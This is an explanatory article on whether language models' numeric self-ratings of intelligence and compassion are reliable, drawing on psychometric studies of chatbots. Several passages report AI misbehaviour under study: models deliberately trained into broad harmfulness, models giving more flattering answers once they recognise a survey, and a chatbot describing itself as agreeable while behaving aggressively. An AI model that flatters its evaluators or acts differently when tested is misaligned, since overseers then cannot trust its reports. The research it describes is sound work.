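# Asking language models to rate their own intelligence and compassion: how reliable the scores are

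## What a self-rating is and how a chatbot produces one

A self-rating is the number a language model gives when asked to place itself on a scale, as in "From 0 to 10, how intelligent are you, and how compassionate?" A chatbot such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini will often answer with numbers, perhaps an 8 and a 7, and a sentence of qualification. Intelligence and compassion are traits, meaning lasting tendencies or abilities that should show across many situations. Many people ask for these ratings out of curiosity, but AI companies and researchers ask models to assess themselves too. *Don't Ask* (Martorell and Bianchi, 2026) points out that the AI company Anthropic has its models rate their own sentiment numerically in welfare assessments. *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment* (Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff, 2026)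 suggests asking models about their own harmfulness as one safety check among others.

Few studies directly ask language models to rate their own intelligence or compassion. Most of the evidence comes from closely related questions, such as personality questionnaires and ratings of confidence or mood, and some of those results apply here more than others.

### From the question to a digit

A language model is a program that has learned from a vast amount of text to predict how a text continues. It works in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Conde, Grandury and colleagues (2025) explain in *Adding LLMs to the psycholinguistic norming toolbox* that the model outputs a probability for every token in its dictionary at each step, and the software then draws one token at random, weighted by those probabilities. The software adds that token to the text and repeats the process. If the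 request ends with "answer with a single number", most of the probability should fall on a few digits.

Suppose a model asked to rate its intelligence answers 7 with probability 0.2, 8 with probability 0.6 and 9 with probability 0.2 (these figures are invented). Two people who ask it separately will get different numbers 56% of the time. The average over many answers is 8. A single answer has a standard deviation (its typical distance from the average) of about 0.63 points, while the mean of a hundred answers has one of about 0.06. A screenshot of a chatbot giving itself a 9 is therefore weak evidence of what it usually answers.

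A setting called temperature controls how much the draws vary. The model first computes a raw score z for each token, and the software divides these scores by the temperature T before turning them into probabilities:

p(i) = exp(z(i) / T) / Σ exp(z(j) / T)

where the sum runs over all tokens j. Low temperatures sharpen the distribution and high ones flatten it, and at zero, as *On the Role of Temperature Sampling in Test-Time Scaling* (2025) sets out, the software always takes the token with the highest score. If the invented figures above hold at a temperature of 1, the 8 comes up about 82% of the time at 0.5 and only 46% of the time at 2. Zero ought to make the reply perfectly repeatable, but Conde and colleagues warn that many commercial models still vary slightly there, possibly because of how the computation is split across processors.

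Researchers who can see the probability of each answer can average over all of them instead of relying on one sampled answer. In *Can GPT replace human raters?* (2025), a study of ratings for metaphors, GPT-3.5 gave "Evolution is a lottery" a 2 with probability 0.768, a 3 with probability 0.195 and a 1 with probability 0.037. Weighting each answer by its probability gives a rating of 2.158, while the most likely answer is 2. Martorell and Bianchi compute their ratings in the same way, on a scale from 0 to 9, which keeps every answer to one digit.

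Ordinary chat users have no such access, and even programmers have lost some of the controls. A post on OpenAI's developer forum, *GPT-5 models*, reproduces the error message that appears when someone sets GPT-5's temperature to anything but 1, and OpenRouter's *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide* lists temperature among the settings that Claude 5 Sonnet ignores. The remaining option is to ask many times and take the mean. Vaugrante and colleagues did this with OpenAI's GPT-4.1 models. In one question, they asked the model to place itself on a scale from 0, "completely honest", to 10, "completely dishonest". They wrote ten paraphrases of each question and ran each one fifty times at a temperature of 1, which gave 500 answers per question. They discarded replies without a number, such as a remark that an AI language model has no scale rating. This rule is sensible, but it means the average covers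 only the replies in which the model gave a rating.

Many current models write out reasoning before they answer, and some have no setting to turn this off. OpenAI's documentation lists GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol as models without a "none" setting for reasoning, while GPT-6 Sol has one. The digit a model gives then depends on that reasoning. Reasoning that happens to dwell on solved mathematics problems could make a 9 more likely, while reasoning about invented citations could make a 6 more likely, so chance affects the rating before the model writes the digit. Martorell and Bianchi did not let their models reason first, so their findings may not hold for models that do.

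Conde and colleagues advise against trusting a chatbot's explanation, given afterwards, of why it chose an 8, because the model may list the considerations a textbook would recommend whether or not they affected the score.

### What moves the probabilities

The probabilities of the possible digits depend first on the text the model learned from, which includes people describing themselves, people judging each other, reviews of chatbots and a lot of science fiction about thinking machines. Further training, called post-training, then turns the text predictor into an assistant with a set manner and character. It can teach the model to be modest or cheerful, or to deny having feelings, and each of these habits affects the digit it gives.

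Vaugrante and colleagues showed that further training can greatly change a model's self-rating, even when the training material seems unrelated to self-description. They trained GPT-4.1 models on 800 trivia questions with wrong answers, which is known to make models broadly harmful in their other replies. Then they asked the models whether they were good or evil, honest or dishonest, and so on for six pairs of traits. On a scale from 0 (fully benign) to 1 (fully malign), the average self-rating rose from 0.04 before this training to 0.67 after it. It fell to 0.15 when the researchers then trained the same models on correct answers to the same questions.

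These figures average over four ways of asking. The trivia-trained models rated themselves most harmful when they had to choose between two words and least harmful when they had to give a number. The experiment shows that training can change a self-rating a lot. Because it used moral traits and deliberately spoiled models, it doesn't show how much of an ordinary chatbot's 8 for intelligence is due to ordinary post-training.

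Companies that build products on a model usually add a system prompt, a block of instructions placed before the user's first message. Conde and colleagues note that this prompt influences the model's behaviour and that the public often cannot read it. A homework helper instructed to be humble and a companion app instructed to be warm could run on the same model and rate their own compassion differently.

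Earlier turns in a conversation can also affect a chatbot's self-rating. Martorell and Bianchi ran ten-turn conversations with eight fairly small open models and, at each turn, asked the model to rate how happy, interested, focused or impulsive it was. They left each rating question out of the later turns so that the models couldn't repeat their earlier answers. Average ratings still rose between the first turn and the tenth, by 0.30 to 0.86 points depending on the state. A mood may change during a conversation, but a trait such as intelligence should not, so a similar rise in an intelligence score would reflect something other than intelligence.

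Earlier ratings can also influence later ones. If someone asks about intelligence and compassion in one message, the model generates the second rating with the first already in its context. Conde and colleagues therefore put each item to the model in a fresh session, and they suggest checking any list of ratings by running it in two different orders. Even small changes of wording can shift the result.

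Asking the question also changes the internal state it is meant to measure. Martorell and Bianchi built "probes", which are directions in a model's internal activity that separate, for example, happy-sounding replies from sad-sounding ones. They read each probe over the model's last reply before the rating question, and again at the point where the answer begins. Where rating and probe correlated reliably, the earlier reading explained 2.0% of the variation in the ratings and the later one 13.6%. A neutral question about the length of the previous reply shifted the probes just as much as a question about feelings. The models seem to form the rating largely when the question arrives, and to draw relatively little on an existing state. This result covers only moods, with a single wording, in models far smaller than the leading chatbots. A lasting trait might behave differently, though nothing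 in the mechanism stores a value for it that the model could look up.

### A scale from a rock to a mindful human

MJ Ladiosa, a retired florist with no academic affiliation, has put the same kind of question to Google's chatbot month after month, first under its old name Bard and then as Gemini. Ladiosa's site describes 32 months of this and makes no claim to peer review. The prompt, printed on the project page *AI Self-Assessment*, has the chatbot place itself between 0 and 10 for sentiment, empathy, awareness, self-awareness, consciousness and sentience. Intelligence is missing, and empathy comes closest to compassion. Six points on the scale carry an anchor, a description of what the number stands for:

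| Point | Anchor |
|---|---|
| 0 | a rock |
| 1 | plant systems |
| 4 | a reptile such as a garter snake, or a small bird |
| 6 | a mammal such as an elephant, pig, dog or cat |
| 9 | a human without a sense of self or mindfulness |
| 10 | a human who practises mindfulness and self-reflection |

Conde and colleagues recommend anchoring a scale by saying what its ends mean, because otherwise the model has to interpret the scale without guidance and may use only a narrow range of scores. Without anchors, a 10 for intelligence could mean the cleverest human, the best chatbot on the market or the most capable mind possible, and a model could reasonably answer 9 on one reading and 3 on another.

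Besides fixing the ends of the scale, Ladiosa's anchors imply that rocks, snakes, dogs and people can all be ranked on it, that the ranking is the same for all six traits, and that a chatbot has a place in it. The project page defines awareness as "understanding of surroundings and information processing". A chatbot processes a great deal of information but has no surroundings in the sense a snake does, and it must combine the two in one number. The scale also ranks a human who meditates above one who doesn't, even on sentience, the ability to feel and perceive, which is contentious. The only way for a chatbot to answer that the comparison makes no sense is to decline to give a number.

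The spacing of the labels could also influence the answer. Humans occupy only 9 and 10, and the dog sits at 6, which leaves 7 and 8 unlabeled. A model that post-training has taught to deny being human, but that plainly handles language better than a dog, could choose one of those numbers. If the same model has also learned to deny having feelings, it could choose the rock's 0 for sentiment. Either score might reflect only a trained habit and the placement of the labels. Moving the dog to 3 and checking whether the model's score also drops would be one way to test this.

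Comparing scores across months is also difficult. Another version of the page, *Gemini's Self-Assessment*, replaces "empathy" with "cognitive empathy", which works "through simulation", and defines consciousness as an inner voice, so scores given under the two sets of definitions would not be comparable. Any jump in the charts when Google replaced Bard with Gemini has a simpler explanation in the models' different training than in Ladiosa's interpretation, which is that the charts show the death of Bard and the birth of Gemini. The score in a single reply can also shift by a point by chance.

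### Stable, accurate, and known from the inside

In psychology, reliability is the degree to which a measurement gives the same result when someone repeats it or asks in an equivalent way. A kitchen scale is reliable if the same bag of flour weighs 500 grams every time. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) distinguishes agreement between occasions, between alternative wordings, and between several questions about the same trait. For AI models, *Machine Psychometrics* (2026) adds agreement across random seeds, tool configurations and model versions. A chatbot at temperature zero may give the same rating every time someone repeats a question, but a different rating when someone rewords it.

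Validity is how well a score measures what it is said to measure. A written quiz on road signs may be a good test of whether someone knows the signs but a poor test of how well they drive. Similarly, a self-rating for compassion might measure only how politely a model has learned to describe itself.

Checking the validity of a self-rating requires a criterion, an independent measure to compare the score with. If a person claims to be an excellent driver, the criterion could be an examiner's marks on a road test. For a chatbot, it could be results on a reasoning test or how it responds to a distressed user.

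Correlation, written r, describes how closely two measures rise and fall together, on a scale from -1 to +1. Height and weight correlate positively among adults, and outdoor temperature correlates negatively with heating bills. A correlation requires many cases, so one chatbot's self-rating of 8 cannot correlate with anything. If twenty chatbots all answer 8, their scores cannot correlate with anything either, even if each chatbot gives the same answer every time it is asked.

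Low reliability limits how valid a measure can be shown to be. *From Prompts to Constructs* states that the correlation between a measure and its criterion cannot exceed the square root of the measure's reliability. With a reliability of 0.40 and a perfect criterion, the correlation can be at most √0.40, or about 0.63. *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* (2025) notes that high reliability is necessary for high validity but not sufficient.

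We can therefore ask whether a self-rating is stable, whether it is accurate, and whether it comes from self-knowledge. A score can be stable but inaccurate. For example, a chatbot might give itself a 9 for arithmetic however the question is worded, yet get most of its sums wrong. A score can also be stable and accurate without coming from self-knowledge. A chatbot that gets nine sums in ten right might base its 9 on published reviews saying that chatbots are good at arithmetic. Anyone who had read those reviews could have given the same score, so it is not evidence of privileged access, meaning knowledge a model has of itself that such an outsider lacks.

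The spoiled GPT-4.1 models show the same difficulty in practice. Vaugrante and colleagues measured harmfulness separately by having a judge model score replies to 320 provocative prompts. Across 15 model variants, self-assessed and measured harmfulness had a rank correlation (a measure of how closely two orderings match) of 0.79. This is encouraging evidence that the self-ratings are accurate, but the researchers are more cautious about calling it self-knowledge, because training on bad answers may also teach a model to describe itself as bad without examining anything. The two measures also didn't always change by similar amounts. When the researchers retrained the smallest trivia model, GPT-4.1 nano, on correct answers, its self-rating on the harmless-to-harmful scale dropped from 0.63 to 0.17, while its measured harmfulness dropped only from 0.73 to 0.60.

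## Whether the same question gets the same score

The simplest way to check a self-rating is to ask the identical question again in a fresh session. Stricter checks change something that should not affect the score. A researcher can reword the question, reverse the order of the answer options, change the scale from 0 to 10 into 0 to 100, or send the items of a questionnaire one at a time instead of all in one message. The question can also go to the next version of the same chatbot, but a different score there isn't necessarily an error, because the new version may really be more or less compassionate than the old one.

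A score may not be trustworthy even if it hardly changes when the question is repeated, which is the only check most people make. An invented example shows why.

### Three phrasings of one question

Suppose a researcher asks a chatbot to rate its own compassion, wording the question three ways and asking each version five times. Phrasing A is a plain question with a scale from 0 to 10. Phrasing B adds a remark that an AI has no feelings. Phrasing C asks for a number from 0 to 100, which the researcher divides by ten.

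| Phrasing | Answers | Mean | Sum of squared distances from that mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8, 8, 9, 8, 8 | 8.2 | 0.8 |
| B | 3, 4, 3, 3, 4 | 3.4 | 1.2 |
| C | 8.5, 8.5, 9, 8.5, 8.5 | 8.6 | 0.2 |

The five answers to each phrasing differ by at most one point, but the compassion score is about 8 with phrasing A and about 3 with phrasing B. Someone who used only one phrasing could cite five nearly identical answers to support their score.

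Eta squared, written η², is the share of all the variation that comes from differences between groups. Here the groups are the phrasings:

η² = SS(between) / SS(total)

SS stands for "sum of squares". SS(total) adds up the squared distance of every answer from the overall mean. SS(between) does the same after replacing each answer with the mean answer for its phrasing. η² is 0 if all the phrasings have the same mean, and 1 if the means differ but the answers within each phrasing never vary.

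The fifteen answers add up to 101, so the overall mean is 6.73. The mean for phrasing A is 1.47 above it, B's is 3.33 below and C's is 1.87 above. The squares of these distances are 2.15, 11.11 and 3.48, which add up to 16.75 (allowing for rounding). Each phrasing has five answers, so SS(between) is 5 × 16.75, or 83.73. The variation within the phrasings is 0.8 + 1.2 + 0.2 = 2.2, so SS(total) is 85.93 and η² = 83.73 / 85.93 = 0.974. Wording accounts for about 97% of the variance, and repeating the question accounts for the rest.

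Nearly all of this comes from phrasing B. Without it, η² falls to 0.29 and every answer lies between 8 and 9, so the longer scale makes little difference in this example. B is only partly a fair rewording, because it hints that compassion requires feelings, and a lower score is a sensible response to that hint. But a plain question doesn't specify what compassion means for a machine. If the score can drop by five points depending on which meaning the model uses, an 8 means little without the exact question that produced it.

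Eta squared (η²) measures the share of the variation in scores explained by phrasing, not the size of that variation. If one phrasing always gives 80 out of 100 and another always gives 81, η² is 1, even though the difference is too small to matter, so it is best to report the gap in points as well.

Repeating the same wording doesn't solve the problem, because 500 runs of phrasing A would estimate the 8.2 very precisely but never reveal the 3.4. Vaugrante and colleagues spread their 500 runs over ten paraphrases, a design that can separate the effects of wording and chance.

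Real models show the same pattern, though less extremely. *Probing the Preferences of a Language Model* (2025) gave Claude models and Hermes 3.1, an open model, a wellbeing questionnaire of 42 statements. The models rated each statement from 1 to 7 in a separate session, so totals could run from 42 to 294. With the plain prompt, Claude Opus 4 averaged 177.7 over twenty runs, with a standard deviation of 4.8. When the prompt included a code block, it averaged 204.0 (standard deviation 4.5). Four other alterations, including mathematical symbols and flower emojis, raised its average by 16 to 21 points. Applying the formula above to the published means and standard deviations gives an η² of about 0.80 across the six versions.

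The largest of these jumps, 26 points, is about a tenth of the scale, or one point on a scale from 0 to 10. That is much smaller than the gap in the invented example, but several times larger than the spread that repeated runs would show. The direction was also hard to predict. Claude Sonnet 3.7's score fell by 16 points with the mathematical symbols and rose by 43 when the prompt included a dialogue. The model version mattered about as much as the prompt. With the same plain prompt, Sonnet 3.7 averaged 210 and its successor, Sonnet 4, averaged 170.

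### Formats that should be equivalent

Researchers noticed the problem early because they were giving chatbots personality questionnaires. The respondent rates statements such as "I love to help others" on a Likert scale, a numbered scale of agreement that often runs from 1 to 5. Many of these questionnaires measure the "Big Five" traits: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism (a tendency towards worry and other negative emotions). Agreeableness is the trait closest to compassion, and intelligence is not among the five.

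Gupta, Song and Anumanchipalli (2023), in *Self-Assessment Tests are Unreliable Measures of LLM Personality*, took three prompt formats from three earlier studies and used all of them on the same models. One format listed lettered options from "very accurate" to "very inaccurate". Another listed numbered options from "very much like me" to "not like me at all". The last simply asked for a number from 1 to 5. They also ran each format with its scale reversed. The questionnaire had 300 statements, 60 for each trait, and they set the temperature to 0.01 so that chance played almost no part. ChatGPT, in its 2023 form, scored as follows on three of the traits:

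| Format | Agreeableness | Extraversion | Neuroticism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lettered options | 3.72 | 4.57 | 4.27 |
| Lettered options, reversed | 3.93 | 4.02 | 4.02 |
| Numbered options | 3.08 | 3.22 | 3.20 |
| Numbered options, reversed | 3.35 | 3.72 | 3.75 |
| Plain number | 2.68 | 2.47 | 2.52 |
| Plain number, reversed | 3.22 | 3.60 | 3.55 |

When the response format changed from lettered options to a plain number, the model's extraversion score fell by 2.1 points on a scale that spans four points. Agreeableness fell by about one point, equivalent to 2.6 points on a scale from 0 to 10. All five trait scores fell, including extraversion and neuroticism, though no one would expect a change in character to lower both. This suggests that the format affected how the model used the scale more than it affected any picture the model had of itself.

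For each model, Gupta and colleagues made thirty statistical comparisons between formats, six for each trait. ChatGPT's scores differed significantly in 29 of them. For Llama 2, Meta's family of open models, scores differed significantly in 24 comparisons for the version with 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), 26 for the 13-billion version and 19 for the 70-billion version. Chance alone would produce one or two significant differences in thirty comparisons. According to the studies that Gupta and colleagues cite, human personality scores hardly change when researchers reverse the options.

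The three formats differ in several ways, including the labels, the position of the statement and the punctuation, so we can't tell from the experiment which difference mattered. But three research teams, each using one of these reasonable prompts, would have described ChatGPT differently. These models are now very old, however, and far weaker than current ones.

### Larger models, longer reasoning, earlier questions

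*Persistent Instability in LLM's Personality Measurements*, a paper by Tosato, Helbling and colleagues for the 2026 AAAI conference, reports a much larger test on newer models. They collected more than two million answers from 25 open models. Their test framework, PERSIST, uses a 44-item Big Five questionnaire and a 27-item questionnaire on manipulativeness, narcissism and psychopathy. Each model answered the items in 250 random orders, and in another experiment it answered 100 paraphrases of each item. Most of the experiments ran at temperature zero, so any variation came from the changes to the prompt. The prompt, printed in Tosato and colleagues' 2025 preprint, presents the task as a psychological evaluation and requires a single digit with no explanation.

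Larger models gave steadier answers, but even those with more than 400 billion parameters had standard deviations above 0.3 on the five-point scale, equivalent to about 0.75 on a scale from 0 to 10. This figure describes answers to individual items, so it is a fair guide to how much the answer to a single question such as "How compassionate are you?" would vary. Questionnaire scores vary less because they average many items, and some of the variation cancels out. Tosato and colleagues also warn that large models may be steadier partly because they give extreme scores. A model that already answers 5 to every flattering statement can't go any higher. The preprint had reported standard deviations above 0.4 and an average shift of 20% of the scale from reordering alone. The published version lowers the first figure and leaves out the second, so the 20% figure is superseded.

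Reordering the questions matters only if the earlier ones stay in the conversation. Keeping them there made scores much more variable in models under 50 billion parameters and less variable in the four larger models. Paraphrasing the questions caused more variation than reordering them in the larger models, but made no significant difference in the smaller ones. A large chatbot might therefore give consistent scores within one conversation but respond differently when a question is reworded.

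Tosato and colleagues also compared models with reasoning switched on and off, this time at a temperature of 0.6. Most models, including two Claude models, gave more variable answers with reasoning on. OpenAI's open GPT-OSS models became more variable as their reasoning effort increased. At the same time, several of the models became more certain of each individual digit. A plausible explanation is that the reasoning differs from run to run. A reasoning model's confidence in a score therefore doesn't show that it would give the same score again.

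The model's answers varied less than the standard assistant's when the prompt told it to answer as a Buddhist monk, and more when the prompt described a person with schizophrenia.

Rewriting questionnaire items to suit language models is not enough to make the scores stable. Tosato and colleagues adapted items that hardly apply to a chatbot, changing "depressed, blue", for example, to "Focuses on negative aspects". The answers varied just as much. A direct question about intelligence may have the same problem, even though it sounds natural enough for a chatbot.

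Some self-ratings stay stable when the format changes. In *Beyond Confidence*, Bhattacharyya, Khanna and colleagues (2026) had twelve models complete tasks from 38 sets and then rate their own effort, ability and understanding from 1 to 10. The ratings stayed largely the same when the researchers replaced the numbers with verbal labels, and when they asked for one rating at a time instead of all of them together. Each model had just finished a particular task and still had its answer in the context. A question about general intelligence has no such reference point, so the result probably applies better to "How well did you do on this problem?" than to "How intelligent are you?"

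### A chatbot in therapy

In *When AI Takes the Couch*, Khadangi, Marxen and colleagues (2025) cast ChatGPT, Grok and Gemini as therapy clients. Over periods of up to four weeks, they asked the models about their "early years", fears and self-criticism, reassuring them throughout that a therapist was listening. They then gave the models standard questionnaires on anxiety, worry, empathy and other traits, either one item per message or the whole questionnaire at once.

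In its extended thinking mode, ChatGPT got very different scores when it received a questionnaire one item at a time than when it received the whole questionnaire in one message. Item by item, it scored 12 out of 21 on a common anxiety scale, which would be moderate anxiety in a person, and 80 out of 80 on a worry scale. With the whole questionnaire, it scored 0 on anxiety and 16 on worry, the lowest possible total. ChatGPT and Grok often named the questionnaire when they received it whole, since it is easier to identify that way than from a single item, and then gave answers that indicated few or no symptoms.

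Gemini 3.0 Pro showed the opposite pattern, scoring 15 on the anxiety scale when given one item at a time and 19 when given the whole questionnaire. So no general rule can correct the scores for how the questions were asked. Anthropic's Claude has no score because it declined to play the client or to answer the questionnaires as descriptions of an inner life.

The empathy results are the most relevant to compassion. On one empathy questionnaire, ChatGPT in extended thinking mode scored 35 out of 80 when given the items one at a time and 61 when given them all together. In standard thinking mode, with the items given one at a time, it scored 71. On another empathy questionnaire, with a maximum of 64, the same three conditions gave 57, 61 and 57. The scores varied by 36 points on the first questionnaire but only 4 on the second, so how much ChatGPT's empathy seems to depend on the way it is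 tested varies with the questionnaire.

The study supports a narrower conclusion than its title suggests. Khadangi and colleagues report one score per condition and no measure of spread, so some of the differences may be due to chance. They also gave the questionnaires after the therapy conversations and report no matching run without them. The scores therefore show the effect of how the questionnaires were given, but not how much the therapy added. The study is still a useful warning about long, emotional chats, because a user who has spent an hour drawing out a chatbot's supposed sorrows is not asking a neutral question when they then ask how compassionate it is.

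### The case for reliable scores

Serapio-García, Safdari and colleagues (2023) reached a much more favourable verdict in *Personality Traits in Large Language Models*, which was later published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* as *A psychometric framework for evaluating and shaping personality traits*. They tested 18 models with two Big Five questionnaires. To get the variation that the statistics require, they gave each model 1,250 versions of each item, combining 50 short biographies, five introductory phrases and five ways of presenting the answer options. They told the model to answer in a way that matched the biography, which might mention a favourite holiday or a liking for remodelling homes.

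Reliability here meant internal consistency, the degree to which different items about the same trait rise and fall together. The usual measure is Cronbach's alpha. In its standardised form, for k items with an average correlation of r̄ between them,

α = k r̄ / (1 + (k − 1) r̄)

A reliability value close to 1 means that the items form a coherent group. Flan-PaLM 62B, a Google model with instruction tuning (further training to follow requests), had reliability figures in the middle to high 0.90s. PaLM 62B, the same model without that training, had alphas between −0.55 and 0.67. Among instruction-tuned models, the larger ones generally did better. For Flan-PaLM 540B and GPT-4o, scores for the same trait on the two questionnaires correlated at 0.90 on average.

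This is evidence that the models' answers follow a pattern. If the models had picked digits at random or reacted to each item separately, their answers to different items would not have been correlated, and their scores on the two questionnaires would not have agreed.

Gupta and colleagues object that the method resembles asking one person to impersonate many people, testing each character, and then declaring the test reliable for that person. This objection is strong if the aim is to find out what a chatbot is like by default, but weaker if the aim is to learn whether it can keep up a given character across hundreds of items, which matters to anyone who builds characters with chatbots.

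Serapio-García and colleagues rated the reliability of the chat versions of Llama 2 with 13 and 70 billion parameters as excellent. For Llama 2 models of the same sizes, Gupta and colleagues found significant differences between formats in 26 and 19 of 30 comparisons, respectively. Both findings can be true, because correlations ignore a shift that affects every score equally. If three characters score 2, 3 and 4 for agreeableness in one format and 3, 4 and 5 in another, the correlation between the formats is a perfect 1, even though every score has risen by a point. Serapio-García and colleagues measured whether scores keep their pattern across items and characters, while Gupta and colleagues measured whether the level of the scores changes with the format.

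People who ask a chatbot to rate itself want to know how much of a trait it has, and they have one respondent, one item and no set of characters to rank. Cronbach's alpha can't be calculated for a single item, because it depends on correlations between items. It also rises with the number of items, so a 60-item questionnaire with an average correlation of only 0.2 has an alpha of 0.94. The high alphas for long questionnaires therefore don't show that a single compassion score of 8 is reliable. The studies do disagree on interpretation, because Gupta and colleagues advise against using these questionnaires to measure a model's personality at all.

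### Consistency without a trait

High internal consistency can also come from a response bias, a habit of answering that shifts the scores whatever the trait. Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, separated the two in 56 models. They describe each answer x with the equation

x = m + k(θ − m) + b + ε

where m is the middle of the scale, θ is the trait, b is the bias and ε is noise. The sign k is +1 for a statement that points towards the trait and −1 for one that points away from it. "I worry about things" and "I keep my cool" point in opposite directions for neuroticism. A respondent who answers from the trait will agree with one and disagree with the other. A respondent with a habit of choosing high numbers will agree with both.

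Average answers to the two kinds of statement correlated negatively across nearly 21,000 people (−0.69 to −0.82, depending on the trait) but positively across the 56 models (0.61 to 0.81). By this method, bias accounts for 81 to 90% of the differences between models and 9 to 16% of the differences between people. The models' alphas were 0.85 to 0.96 on questionnaires where almost every item points the same way, but on balanced ones the average correlation between items fell to about zero. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) also warns that high internal consistency can hide a failure to measure the intended traits.

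On average, the ten commercial models had about half as much bias as the open ones, but still more than the average person. The two kinds of statement produced noticeably different profiles even for Claude Opus and GPT-5.4.

This doesn't overturn the results of Serapio-García and colleagues. Their main questionnaire was the same roughly balanced one, so a habit of agreeing would have lowered their alphas. Something tied to the content of the items must have varied across their 1,250 versions, possibly the character in the biography or how much each version encouraged flattering answers. Meyer and colleagues compared models without giving them a character to play. A model can apparently act out a described person coherently but have no measurable profile of its own when it isn't given a character.

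A chatbot's answer to "How compassionate are you?" reflects both the trait and any bias towards high or low numbers. Asking in a separate session how callous it is helps separate the two. If it answers 8 out of 10 for compassion and 4 out of 10 for callousness, half the difference plus the midpoint of 5 gives a trait estimate of 7. Half the sum minus 5 gives a bias of +1 towards high numbers. Two questions make a crude test, and the correction doesn't remove flattery, because a model that tends to present itself well, perhaps because of post-training, will rate its compassion high and its callousness low.

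### Why repeatability would still not be enough

A model could rate its compassion an 8 in every phrasing, format and conversation, and the score could still be inaccurate. For example, developers could train it to answer 8 whenever someone asks, even if it mocks distressed users.

Five of the models that Meyer and colleagues tested gave the same number for all 300 statements in the personality questionnaire. Rewording a statement, or even replacing it with its opposite, made no difference. Their scores were consistent but clearly inaccurate, since these models agreed just as strongly that they worry as that they keep their cool.

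The failure is harder to notice when the answers are plausible. Cambridge Judge Business School's *Personality test shows how AI chatbots mimic human traits* (2025) quotes Serapio-García, whose study made the strongest case for reliable scores, as saying that a chatbot can describe itself as very agreeable in a questionnaire and then behave aggressively in real tasks with the same prompts.

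## Why the scores lean towards flattering answers

Chatbots tend to describe themselves in flattering terms. *Effects of personality steering on cooperative behavior in large language model agents* compares the Big Five scores of three OpenAI models, averaged over twenty runs, with published averages for people. On a scale from 1 to 5, GPT-5 scored 4.27 for agreeableness, compared with a human average of 3.66, and 4.69 for conscientiousness, compared with 3.55. It scored 2.11 for neuroticism, where a lower score is more attractive and people average 3.04. Only its extraversion score was close to the human average, at 3.10 compared with 3.18.

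GPT-5 may really be more agreeable and more careful than most people, but the way it tends to answer questions could also produce these scores, whatever its character.

### Three habits that change a score

Social desirability bias is the tendency to give answers that make the respondent look good. Acquiescence is the tendency to agree with statements regardless of their content. Respondents can also favour certain parts of the scale, such as the ends, the middle, or the area around 7 and 8 on a scale from 0 to 10.

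Reverse-worded items, such as "I keep my cool" in a test of neuroticism, expose acquiescence. Suppose a questionnaire measures compassion with two statements, "I comfort people who are upset" and "Other people's troubles bore me", each on a scale from 1 to 5. The second statement points away from compassion, so the researcher subtracts that answer from 6 before averaging the two. Five invented respondents would score as follows:

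| Respondent | "I comfort people" | "Troubles bore me" | Compassion score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fairly compassionate, no habit | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| Agrees with everything | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Favours the middle | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Gives the flattering answer | 5 | 1 | 5 |
| Fairly compassionate, favours the ends | 5 | 1 | 5 |

On the first statement alone, the respondent who agrees with everything scores the same as the one who accurately describes a compassionate character. Adding the reverse-worded statement moves the agreeable respondent's score to the middle of the scale. The flattering respondent still scores 5, because reverse wording doesn't correct for flattery.

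Acquiescence in the strict sense hardly applies to the question "How compassionate are you, from 0 to 10?", because it contains no statement to agree with. But a habit of choosing high numbers raises the score in the same way, so the separate question about callousness is useful.

### People rate themselves above average too

The better-than-average effect is people's tendency to rate themselves above an average peer. Zell, Strickhouser and colleagues (2019), in *The Better-Than-Average Effect in Comparative Self-Evaluation*, pooled 291 samples with more than 950,000 participants. The average gap between people's ratings of themselves and of an average peer was 0.78 times the standard deviation of those gaps (dz = 0.78). If the gaps follow a bell curve, about 78% of people rate themselves above an average peer.

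The effect was larger for personality traits (0.89) than for abilities (0.51). Zell and colleagues think this is because traits are vaguer and harder for others to check. For difficult abilities, people rated themselves below average (−0.52). Selective publication may have inflated some of these figures. Under the researchers' harshest assumption about it, the overall effect fell to 0.50 and the effect for abilities to 0.09.

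People probably inflate their compassion more than their intelligence. *The psychological mechanisms of the better-than-average effect in the moral and competence domains*, a study of young Japanese adults, cites earlier findings that the effect is stronger for morality than for competence. *On being better than average in values* describes the bias as strongest for attributes that are subjective, abstract and moral. Vanity may not fully explain the bias. Kim, Kwon and Chiu (2017) argue that many people take "average" to mean somewhat worse than the middle person, and most people can truthfully claim to be better than that.

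Language models learn from a great deal of text in which people describe themselves favourably. A model could rate itself favourably just by imitating that text, without having any self-esteem to protect. This is a guess, but it would explain why models from different companies lean towards flattering answers.

Scores that all lean the same way can still be useful for comparisons. Zell and colleagues point out that self-ratings can be too high on average and still put people in nearly the right order. This doesn't help someone who asks one chatbot for one score, because they have nothing to compare it with.

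### Higher scores once the test is recognisable

The best-known evidence of flattery in language models is now old. Salecha, Ireland and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Show Human-like Social Desirability Biases in Survey Responses*, gave a 100-item Big Five questionnaire to models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. They varied the number of items in each prompt and opened a new session for every batch, so that the model never had earlier batches in its context. GPT-4's scores changed as follows:

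| Trait | One item per prompt | Twenty items per prompt | Change in human standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | 3.31 | 4.09 | +1.40 |
| Conscientiousness | 3.25 | 4.20 | +1.42 |
| Extraversion | 3.00 | 3.74 | +0.89 |
| Agreeableness | 3.64 | 4.41 | +1.20 |
| Neuroticism | 2.87 | 2.02 | −1.11 |

All five scores moved in the flattering direction, by 1.20 human standard deviations on average. That shift would move a person from the middle of the population to about the 88th percentile. For agreeableness, the change equals 1.9 points on a scale from 0 to 10.

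Salecha and colleagues attribute the shift to models recognizing that they are taking a personality survey. When shown five random items and asked for their source, GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 3 identified a personality survey more than 90% of the time. When the researchers gave GPT-4 one item per prompt but told it that the item belonged to a personality survey, its scores rose about as much as they had with five items at once. This helps rule out the possibility that longer prompts raise scores for some unrelated reason.

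A single questionnaire item such as "I make friends easily" isn't clearly part of a test, but "How compassionate are you?" is obviously an assessment. If recognizing an assessment triggers flattering answers, a direct request for a self-rating should trigger them immediately. This is an inference, because the experiment didn't include such a request.

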